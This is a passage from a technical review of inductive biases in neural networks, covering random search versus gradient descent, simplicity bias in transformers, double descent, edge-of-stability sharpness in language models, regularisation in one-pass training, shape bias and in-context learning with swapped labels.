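where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Nobody could measure such a small P by sampling, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it from the infinite-width limit, in which the outputs of a random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error 2.3%. For CIFAR10, the bound was 48.5% and the actual error 32.0%. A 48.5% bound is hardly better than guessing between two classes, so it explains little of the network's success on CIFAR10. To apply the bound to a trained network, one must also assume that SGD samples perfect fits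 almost uniformly.

Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that evidence for that assumption can depend on the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues (2023) had reported that random draws which fit the data generalise about as well as networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and random drawing 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while random drawing stayed about the same. Chiang and colleagues' initial weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fitted the data. The gradient then almost vanished, and training stopped before widening the margin.

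Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that random search can fail completely in wide networks. They studied matrix factorisation with a low-rank target and few measurements. In a two-layer factorisation of width k, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries become independent, so randomly drawn weights that fit the measurements approach chance performance on everything else, with the difference shrinking at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem covers linear and tanh factorisations, among others, for any fixed tolerance on the fit. For two linear layers and suitable measurements, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the matrix, so gradient descent has a bias of its own in this setting.

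Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank 1, so when the matrix to be recovered has rank 1, nearly all random fits to the measurements are good. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a bad fit falls at least as fast as 1/depth, but only for linear networks, a rank-1 target and rescaled weights. Their experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements showed the same pattern for width and depth. Peleg and Hein had found that extra depth harms random networks on images. The results may differ because a bias towards rank 1 helps recover a rank-1 matrix but does not necessarily help with images.

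Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a theorem that supports the volume hypothesis for deep ReLU networks. The theorem concerns a network with *W* units in each of *D* layers, whose weights are drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit the data. It assumes that a smaller network, with *w* units in each of *d* layers, can also explain the data.

One can embed the small network in the large one by copying it into *w* units of each layer and nearly cutting off the connections into those units from the spare ones. This restricts about wW incoming weights per layer, or wWD in total, and leaves the rest free. Such copies fill about q^(−wWD) of weight space, where q reflects how precisely the restricted weights must be set. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits *n* random examples with probability about exp(−εn). The copies therefore fill more of weight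 space than the bad fits once εn exceeds wWD log q. Since log q grows at most about linearly with *d*, the error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 30, this formula gives 900,000/n. The large network has about 30 million weights, so the guarantee can become useful with far fewer examples than weights. The guarantee allows for some wrong labels, but if a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound is roughly W times that share. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound uninformative.

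Madhow and Wang's theorem is compatible with Alexander and colleagues' result because its bound gets worse as the network widens, and Alexander and colleagues let the width grow without limit while keeping the number of measurements fixed. Random search can therefore generalise well when data are plentiful relative to the network's width and fail when they are scarce. This fits Pakman and colleagues' measurements, in which the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew.

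Gradient descent can also add a bias through the order in which it learns. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) found that certain networks learn Boolean functions by adding products of inputs in order of degree, so they learn terms like x₂ before terms like x₁x₂. If the target is x₁x₂ but x₁ is always 1 in training, both terms fit equally well, and a network with this bias learns x₂. It then makes errors on new inputs where x₁ is −1. The rule doesn't hold for every architecture. Mingard, Rees and colleagues suspect that biases from the optimiser, beyond random networks' bias towards simple functions, explain much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

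### Why nobody can count a language model's functions

The Boolean network has 128 possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens and a context of 512 tokens has 32,101⁵¹², or about 10²³⁰⁷. We can't list its outputs for all of them. We also can't estimate how often each function appears, because random draws would practically never produce the same function twice. The outputs are also probabilities instead of zeros and ones, so two functions can differ by any small amount.

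Restricting the inputs still leaves too many possible functions to estimate their probabilities by sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues considered only the labels that a four-layer convolutional network gave to 1,000 CIFAR10 images. In 250 random networks, the more probable labellings had fewer class boundaries near the images. But the researchers had to calculate the probabilities from the infinite-width limit, because even two classes allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. For 1,000 contexts, a language model has 32,101¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁵⁰⁷) possible lists of top predictions. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the order in which transformers learn patterns.

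### Simple word statistics first

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, measured which interactions among tokens transformers learn first in natural language. They made modified copies of a text dataset that keep interactions only up to a chosen order. A second-order copy, for example, keeps how pairs of tokens occur together but loses patterns that depend on three or more. During training, the transformers' error on low-order interactions stopped improving while they continued to learn higher-order ones.

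This matches the order in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, but it is weaker evidence of a bias in the network, because the data alone could produce it. A vocabulary of 32,101 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs and 33 trillion ordered triples. Even a program that only counts token combinations would have good estimates for common pairs long before it had them for most triples. Showing that the transformer itself has a bias would require comparing patterns that involve different numbers of tokens but are equally frequent and equally useful for prediction.

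The order of learning still matters for language models, because one-pass training stops before they have learned everything. If a model learns simple patterns first, for whatever reason, the patterns it has not learned when training ends will be mainly complex ones.

Researchers can control the patterns in artificial text. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the last symbol (order-1) or the last three (order-3). An order-3 rule can reproduce any order-1 chain by ignoring the earlier two symbols, so a sequence from an order-1 chain fits both kinds of rule. Given such a sequence, the transformers tended to use the simpler order-1 rule. Larger models, with more attention heads and wider layers, learned both order-1 and order-3 statistics sooner, but this doesn't show that size strengthens the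 preference for simple rules. The preference also concerns how a trained model interprets its current input, and the model may have learned it from its training sequences.

### Double descent and the claim that larger models are simpler

As a network grows, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent that Mingard, Rees and colleagues credit to 2019 work by Belkin and colleagues. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit its training data. At that size there may be only one perfect fit, even if it predicts new data poorly, while a larger network has many, and its bias can determine which one it learns.

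A linear model shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the only training example has a feature of 0.1 and a desired output of 1. A model with one weight must set it to 10, which greatly magnifies any error in the example. If the example also has a second feature with a value of 1, the shortest weight vector that fits it is (0.099, 0.990), with a length of about 1. Adding features can never lengthen the shortest vector that fits, because the larger model can set the new weights to zero.

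In *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) used double descent to argue against the view that inductive biases stop mattering as models and datasets grow. He reasoned that if two networks both fit the training data perfectly but the larger one generalises better, fit can't explain the difference, so the larger one must better satisfy the inductive bias of training. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger network has found a simpler solution. Hubinger was concerned with mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. He regarded them as simple, compressed solutions, so a stronger preference for simplicity in larger models would make them more likely.

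Commenters objected to several steps. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent occurs in some settings but doubted that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones. Another commenter, samsamoa, pointed out that the peak disappears if training is stopped when performance on held-out data stops improving, which is the usual practice. Hubinger found this plausible but replied that larger models could still have better biases without a visible peak.

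John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Maxwell argued that SGD might favour smooth functions, and that this would not be a reason to expect mesa-optimisers, which are supposed to be simple in the sense of having a short description. Maxwell's objection seems the most serious. evhub proposed counting only a model's "essential complexity", but gave no way to measure it, and inferred that the larger model is simpler from the fact that it generalises better, so the argument can't also explain why it generalises better.

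The counting results don't support the claim that wider networks find simpler solutions either. Teney and colleagues found that width has no effect on the complexity of random networks, and Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the probabilities of functions to change little with size once a network can compute all of them. If wider networks do find simpler solutions, the reason is probably how training selects among the solutions that fit the data. That would agree with Peleg and Hein, who attributed the benefit of width to SGD.

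Hubinger's claim also covers only models with zero training error, and he accepted that larger models can be more complex before they reach that point. Shah expected powerful AI systems to have too few weights to fit their data perfectly. Language models trained in one pass through their data stay far from zero training error, so a larger one may predict better because it has learned more patterns, including more complex ones.

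## Learning rate, batch size and flat minima: from image classifiers to language models

Most of the derivations so far assume infinitely small steps. In practice, training takes large steps and computes each one from a small batch of examples, and both affect which solution training finds. In image classifiers, large learning rates and small batches tend to lead to flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, and these solutions often do better on new images. Language models show some of the same training behaviour, but it is much less clear that they benefit from it.

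### The largest stable step

Suppose a network has one weight w and the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, this factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands half as far from it. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands farther away than the last. The limit is a curvature of 2/η = 200, where w jumps back and forth between the same two points. The two-weight network trained on the input (1, 2) needed a learning rate below 2/5 = 0.4 because its loss has a curvature of 5 along that input.

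With many weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, give the curvature along its principal directions, and the largest is called the sharpness. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/η, so a larger learning rate rules out more sharp minima.

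A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows how this changes the outcome. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its only training example has input 1 and desired output 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly, and the sharpness at such a fit is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and 25.04 at (5, 0.2). At a learning rate of 0.1 the sharpness limit is 20, so training can settle at the first fit but not at the second.

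If training starts at (5, 0.21), close to the sharp fit, gradient flow ends nearby, at about (5.00, 0.20), because it never changes a² − b². Under gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the error r = ab − 1 changes sign at every step and at first grows by about half each time, from 0.05 to about 4 after 12 steps. But each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so large errors bring the two weights closer together in size. This lowers the sharpness below 20, the error shrinks again, and training settles at a flatter minimum, at about (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8.

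Both fits compute the same function, since ab = 1 in each. A flatter minimum therefore doesn't have to generalise better. In larger networks, flat and sharp minima can compute different functions, but the same rescaling is possible in any deep ReLU network without added constants. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten changes the sharpness but not the predictions.

### The edge of stability

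Large networks often train at this limit. According to Simon and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. At every learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose gradually to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above it. The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the plateau is called the edge of stability. At the edge, the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

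The plateau is better explained than the rise. Damian and colleagues (2022) showed that when the curvature varies from place to place, oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions, as in the example above. This push balances progressive sharpening. Theorists have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues know of no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones.

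Averaging the loss explains the push. If the weights swing a distance δ to either side of a point, their average loss is about the loss at that point plus ½δ²λ, where λ is the curvature in the direction of the swing. Lowering this average means lowering the curvature as well as the loss. Simon and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues (2025) used this idea to model the whole path of training as gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature. The form and strength of the penalty depend on the optimiser and its settings. The model's predictions closely match the training of realistic networks with several optimisers, but only for full-batch training.

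This matters for the gradient-flow results in earlier sections. The theory of low-rank solutions, for example, assumes that the layers are balanced in size. Gradient flow exactly preserves any balance or imbalance between layers, but large steps change it, as they did with a and b. A derivation that uses gradient flow may therefore predict the wrong solution for a practical learning rate, though adding the curvature penalty might correct the prediction.

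Small batches also lower the curvature of the loss, because using different examples at each step makes the weights fluctuate randomly. According to Simon and colleagues, experiments have found that larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower the curvature more. Raising the batch size partly offsets raising the learning rate, so doubling both and taking half as many steps leaves the path of SGD nearly unchanged.

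### Sharpness in language models

Measuring the sharpness of a language model takes a lot of computation. The standard method can take hundreds of iterations, and it needs second derivatives, which the fast attention code that developers use typically doesn't provide. Most studies have therefore measured networks with about 10 million weights. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) used a substitute that requires less computation to measure models with up to 7 billion weights, the largest language models in which anyone seems to have tracked sharpness during training.

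The method searches for the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss. It doubles or halves the rate until the loss after the step crosses the current loss, then narrows the interval by bisection, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The "critical sharpness" is 2 divided by this critical rate, so a rate of 0.01 gives a sharpness of 200.

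For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the square of the gradient's component in each direction. If the eigenvalues are 200 and 10 and the gradient has components 1 and 3, the critical sharpness is (200 + 9 × 10)/10 = 29, far below the true sharpness of 200. Critical sharpness can therefore understate true sharpness when the gradient has only a small component in the sharpest direction. In small image classifiers trained on full batches, true sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the limit.

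For Adam, the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after rescaling each weight as Adam does. Momentum raises the limit on this sharpness to about 38/η at the common setting of 0.9 with little weight decay. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with a learning rate that rose, stayed constant and then fell. The rising rate pushed the rescaled sharpness down. The sharpness then stayed at the limit while the rate was constant and rose again when the rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but oscillated somewhat below the limit.

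They then measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, and found that progressive sharpening continued throughout training in models of up to 7 billion weights. This is good evidence that the tendency transfers to large models and one-pass training, but weaker evidence about the exact limit, because critical sharpness is only a substitute for the quantity in the theory. Others have checked such substitutes mainly in small models. For example, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness by perturbing the weights, and the estimate closely followed the true value in Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million weights.

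A single number for curvature also leaves out large differences within a model. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) measured the average curvature of each type of layer in GPT-2 small and in a Llama model with 250 million weights. The ranking of layer types by curvature was consistent. It appeared in about the first 2% of training and persisted.

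The optimiser can change the form of the edge of stability. With ordinary gradient descent on the one-weight loss, three things happen at a curvature of 2/η: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses the first, and errors neither grow nor shrink. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights using Muon without momentum, and found that these three things no longer all happen at the same curvature.

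Muon also has an edge of stability, but the classical formula, 2/η, where η is the learning rate, doesn't fully describe it. On average, a Muon step stops lowering the loss when the curvature along the update reaches 2ρ/η, where ρ is the share of the possible first-order improvement that survives the noise in the batch. If 30% survives, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a limit of 60 instead of 200. In models with 130 million weights, the curvature along the update reached this limit before a more general measure of sharpness reached 2/η. Successive updates pointed slightly against each other, more so with larger batches, but never came close to exact reversal.

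Flatness is also an unreliable guide to how well a language model predicts. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model towards weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), language models trained with SAM had the lowest sharpness of the methods compared, but did worse on held-out text than models trained with AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay.

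In fine-tuning, it also matters which loss one considers. Kalra and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning could move a model before its loss on the pretraining text rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved when the steps went beyond this distance, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was better when they stayed within it.

### Training without a perfect fit

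Researchers first became interested in flat minima because classifiers could fit their training data perfectly in many ways. This situation doesn't arise in one-pass training, where each batch contains new text. The loss on each batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text, which leaves almost no gap between training and test performance for a bias to reduce. Performance is limited instead by how much the model has learned when training stops.

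In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) tested whether three forms of regularisation that help image classifiers also help language models. Regularisation here means anything that reduces overfitting, whether an explicit penalty or a side effect of training. His models were transformers trained on C4, a large collection of web text. In those he compared, training and held-out losses stayed close even as he increased model size by a factor of 500 and computation by a factor of 250,000.

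| Practice | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty on the weights | Raises ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 70.3% to 76.4% | Changes the loss of a model with 151 million weights from 2.980 to 2.975 |
| Learning rate near the largest stable one | Best for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Much worse than a lower rate |
| Small batches | Lower test error on ImageNet, despite higher training error | Intermediate batch sizes are best |

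The L2 penalty worked on ImageNet by reducing overfitting. It lowered the ResNet's training accuracy from about 85.6% to 80.7% while raising its test accuracy. The language model had no overfitting to reduce. Xiao trained only one model for each setting, so a difference of 0.005 could easily be chance.

Weight decay alone lowered the language model's loss further, to 2.952. Weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent with plain SGD but not with Adam. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, while AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight directly by a small fraction. Since there was no gap between training and test loss, the gain must have come from better optimisation. Combining weight decay with the L2 penalty gave 2.983, slightly worse than using neither.

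Xiao varied the optimiser, batch size and model size, and removed weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. In every case, the best learning rate was far below the largest stable one, above which training fails altogether. This need not conflict with the edge of stability. Sharpness rises until it meets the limit set by the learning rate, so a model trained at a moderate rate can also reach the edge, in a sharper region.

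The batch-size experiment is the most direct test of whether noise from SGD helps in one-pass training. Xiao trained models with 19 million and 151 million weights at seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and chose the best of 11 learning rates for each. He repeated the smaller model's runs with five random seeds. The loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Small batches make each step noisier and large ones allow fewer steps on the same amount of text, but Xiao leaves open what determines the best size. The result counts against the view that more noise is always better. Xiao compared only losses, so noise may still affect which solution the model reaches.

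### When the text runs out

Xiao's language models were trained on fresh text, but developers can't always find more of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, describe pretraining as moving from a shortage of computation to a shortage of data. A developer with one trillion tokens of text and enough computing power to process five trillion can make five passes through the text, train a larger model, or do some of each.

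When text is repeated, a model can lower its training loss by memorising it, so a gap between training and test loss can open again. There is then a gap for regularisation to reduce, as there was on ImageNet, where Xiao's batch-size runs made 100 passes over the data.

We can't infer from image classifiers how many passes over the training data it takes before regularisation helps a language model. A model large enough to memorise ImageNet's labels may still be far too small to memorise a trillion tokens. Xiao's finding is therefore best taken as a result about training on fresh data, and it holds for a model of any size only as long as the model doesn't overfit.

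### Rankings that reverse with size

Even with fresh data, a comparison between small models may not hold for large ones. Xiao uses the term "scaling-law crossover" for cases where one method does better below a certain model size and another above it. The clearest of his three examples concerns the learning rate.

He trained six-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 6,144 for 200,000 steps each, and compared two rules for the learning rate. The first used 2/1,024 at every width, and the second used 2 divided by the width. The two rates are equal at width 1,024, and at width 6,144 the second is one sixth of the first. Up to width 1,024 the rules gave nearly the same loss, with the first perhaps slightly better. At larger widths the second was consistently better, and its advantage grew with width.

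With the constant learning rate, the loss of the model with width 3,072 jumped between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then recovered. Xiao added QK-norm, which rescales two of the quantities that attention compares, and the jumps disappeared. But the constant rate still did worse in wide models with QK-norm, so the jumps had been a symptom of a poor learning rate.

This crossover has an explanation, since the theory behind μP also divides Adam's learning rate by the width. Xiao found another crossover that remains unexplained. He combined gradient normalisation with stronger weight decay and a different kind of unit, and the combination beat his baseline in small models but lost its advantage at 200 to 300 exaflops of training computation (an exaflop here is 10¹⁸ operations). Standard scaling curves fitted to his runs of up to 40 exaflops predicted the crossover at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, more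 than ten times too high.

These experiments show how easily an inductive bias could appear to reverse as models grow. If a researcher measures a preference in models of several sizes but uses a learning rate that suits only the small ones, the preference may change because of the tuning rather than the size. The experiments compare losses, so they don't show a bias actually reversing.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

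Xiao's results suggest that implicit bias has little effect on the loss in one-pass training, but two models with the same loss can still differ in ways that matter to users. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this in what they call the saturation regime, where a model predicts the true probability of every word and so has the lowest possible loss. Many settings of the weights can do this, so the training procedure again determines which of these equally good solutions is reached.

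To reach saturation, Liu and colleagues generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They trained models with between 2 million and 730 million weights to fill in missing words, then tested them on other tasks, such as identifying the hidden grammatical structure of a sentence. Accuracy on these tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. They also deliberately trained models to do badly on the other tasks without raising the loss.

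They proved that SGD prefers flatter minima in this regime, for a reason specific to language. When a classifier fits its data perfectly, every example's gradient vanishes, and so does the noise, but a language model still receives noisy gradients at its lowest loss. In the earlier example, "mat" follows the context three times as often as "sofa". If a model gives exactly the right probabilities, an example with "mat" pushes the score of "mat" up with strength 1/4, and one with "sofa" pushes it down with strength 3/4. The pushes cancel on average, but each step still moves the weights, and this movement favours flat regions.

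In Liu and colleagues' experiments, flatter models did better on the other tasks. They measured flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, as in the theorem, rather than by the largest eigenvalue. However, the experiments used AdamW while the theorem covers SGD, and the correlation doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement. They also note that training to saturation on real, large-scale text would have taken too much compute. Their results are therefore evidence that an implicit bias can make a difference between models with equal loss, but less direct evidence of how much difference it can make in a large model that is still improving.

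In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) give a small example of behavior that the loss doesn't measure. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model beginnings such as "abaa", which break the second rule but can still satisfy the first if the model adds "bb". Such beginnings have zero probability in the training data, so the model's response to them doesn't affect its loss.

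The transformer's completions satisfied the first rule for 43.7% of these strings, averaged over 20 random seeds. Two other models, trained further to encourage or discourage the rule, reached the same minimal loss but followed the rule at very different rates. The ordinary model's behaviour must therefore come from its inductive bias. Reizinger and colleagues also constructed models that get a task wrong when given examples of it in the prompt, even though their loss is arbitrarily close to that of a model that can learn the task from those examples.

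Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in larger models trained on real text. Their method, Nexus, encourages the gradients from different sources of text to point the same way, so that a step that helps with one source also helps with others. It takes small steps on several batches in turn and gives the total movement to AdamW in place of the usual gradient. They compared it with ordinary AdamW at five model sizes.

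| Weights, excluding embeddings | Gain in average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.8 points |
| 300 million | 1.5 points |
| 520 million | 1.7 points |
| 1.2 billion | 2.6 points |
| 2.3 billion | 3.2 points |

The pretraining losses with and without Nexus differed by less than 0.01 at every model size. For the largest model, they were 1.602 with Nexus and 1.606 without. Chen, Zhang and colleagues expected the gains to grow with model size, because a larger model has more solutions with the same loss for a bias to select from. If they are right, implicit bias could matter more in large language models than in small ones, even though it barely affects the loss.

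However, the evidence for the trend is not strong. The gains at the three smallest sizes are below the 2 points that Chen, Zhang and colleagues consider non-trivial. Much of the gain at the largest size comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. With a different learning-rate schedule, ordinary AdamW reached 60% on GSM8K and Nexus 59%, although Nexus still gained 2.4 points on average. The proposed mechanism also doesn't fit this benchmark well, because Nexus made the gradients on GSM8K slightly less similar to those on the pretraining data. The results for losses are more consistent, with Nexus lowering the average loss on the benchmark tasks by about 0.03 under both schedules.

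Nexus also adds a bias on purpose, so its success doesn't show that standard optimisers differ in the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss on other tasks against the pretraining loss for AdamW and Muon, and the two curves almost overlapped. The theory of linear classifiers predicts that Adam and Muon favour different margins, but that difference had no visible effect on these models' loss on other tasks at equal pretraining loss.

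## Measured preferences that change with model size

Researchers have measured some preferences of neural networks but not derived them. They test a trained network on inputs where two cues that usually agree suggest different answers, and count how often its answers follow each cue. Small and large networks have given very different results on such tests, so a preference measured in a small network may not hold in a large one. But the larger networks usually had more training data too, and often a different architecture, so size isn't always the reason for the difference.

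### Shape or texture

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, and a classifier could use either to label it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images in 16 classes, using only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly when shown separately.

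Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network classifies 100 of these images and its answer matches the shape 15 times, the texture 45 times and neither 40 times, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%.

People almost always chose the shape, while the four networks, all trained on ImageNet, mostly chose the texture. Five years later, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for the model ViT-22B after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

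| Tested | Approximate number of weights | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 95.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 22.1% |
| AlexNet | 61 million | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 17.2% |
| ViT-22B | 22 billion | 87% |

The results for the four early networks gave no reason to expect the last row, since the largest of them relied most on texture. ViT-22B has about 850 times as many weights as ResNet-50, but it also trained on about 4 billion images, some 3,000 times as many as ImageNet contains, and uses attention instead of convolutions.

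Changing only the training data can produce nearly the whole difference. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every image has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original ImageNet.

They also tested networks that can use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, such a network had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary test images but only 10.0% of stylised ones. Texture is therefore often enough to classify ordinary images, so the network's inductive bias determines whether it uses texture or shape. In the stylised images, only shape still predicts the class. Because the test measures the combined result of inductive bias and data, the 81% doesn't mean that ResNet-50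 acquired a different inductive bias, and ViT-22B's 87% may come more from its 4 billion images than from its 22 billion weights.

Stylised images can also serve as augmentation, meaning altered copies added to the training set. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones, reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Random cropping, a much more common augmentation, may favour texture, because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but keeps its surface. But cropping doesn't force a texture preference, since ViT-22B also trained on random crops and doesn't have one.

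Shape bias also depends on architecture. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) tested a convolutional network with unusually wide filters, 31 positions across, and found a much higher shape bias than in networks with filters three positions across, including one of the same overall design. Larger models don't always have a stronger shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared two related models that match images with captions. The one with 8 billion weights was more accurate than the one with 5 billion but had a significantly lower shape bias.

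### Labels in the prompt or prior knowledge

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model could learn the rule from them or rely on what it learned about these words in training. To distinguish the two, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labelled "negative". They scored the answers by the true labels. A model that ignores the swap keeps its high accuracy, one that guesses gets about 50%, and one that follows the swapped labels falls below 50%.

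The tests used 16 examples of each class, and the results were averaged over several tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. The accuracy of GPT-3 models, which have 350 million to 175 billion weights, did not fall below chance. The lowest accuracy for PaLM, a Google model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, was 31%. Flan-PaLM, a variant that Google further trained to follow instructions, did not fall below chance at any size.

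Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size. The PaLM results support this, because all three versions had the same training data and procedure. But the general claim is partly circular, because they count every GPT-3 model as small for behaving like a small model, even though the largest has 175 billion weights. The size of text-davinci-002 isn't public.

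A second test used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model could learn their meaning only from the examples. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion weights and did well only at 540 billion. In classifying sentiment, even small models beat chance. The size at which the ability appears therefore depends on the task.

Some later models follow swapped labels at much smaller sizes. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The table gives the accuracy of five of them on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

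| Model | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 63.0% |

Krishna Kumar's "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match both, so any model would score zero, and the measured rate of zero doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models of this size can't override what labels mean. The accuracies are more informative. The Llama base model gave the swapped label in 62.6% of its answers on SST-2, although it stayed above 50% accuracy on two sets of paraphrases. Instruction tuning made it follow the swapped labels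 less, as with PaLM. The three Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

The number of examples also matters. The Llama base model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 83.4% with two swapped examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and it was still falling fast when the test ended. Lu and colleagues used 32. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise found that a model needed substantially more examples to swap sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A model that seems unable to override its prior knowledge may just need more examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned swapped labels on tasks that require understanding a given text.

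Small models don't ignore the labels in a prompt. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Repeating one label is easier than learning swapped labels, which requires linking each class to a word that contradicts it. Still, the result rules out the simple explanation that small models rely on prior knowledge and large ones on the prompt.

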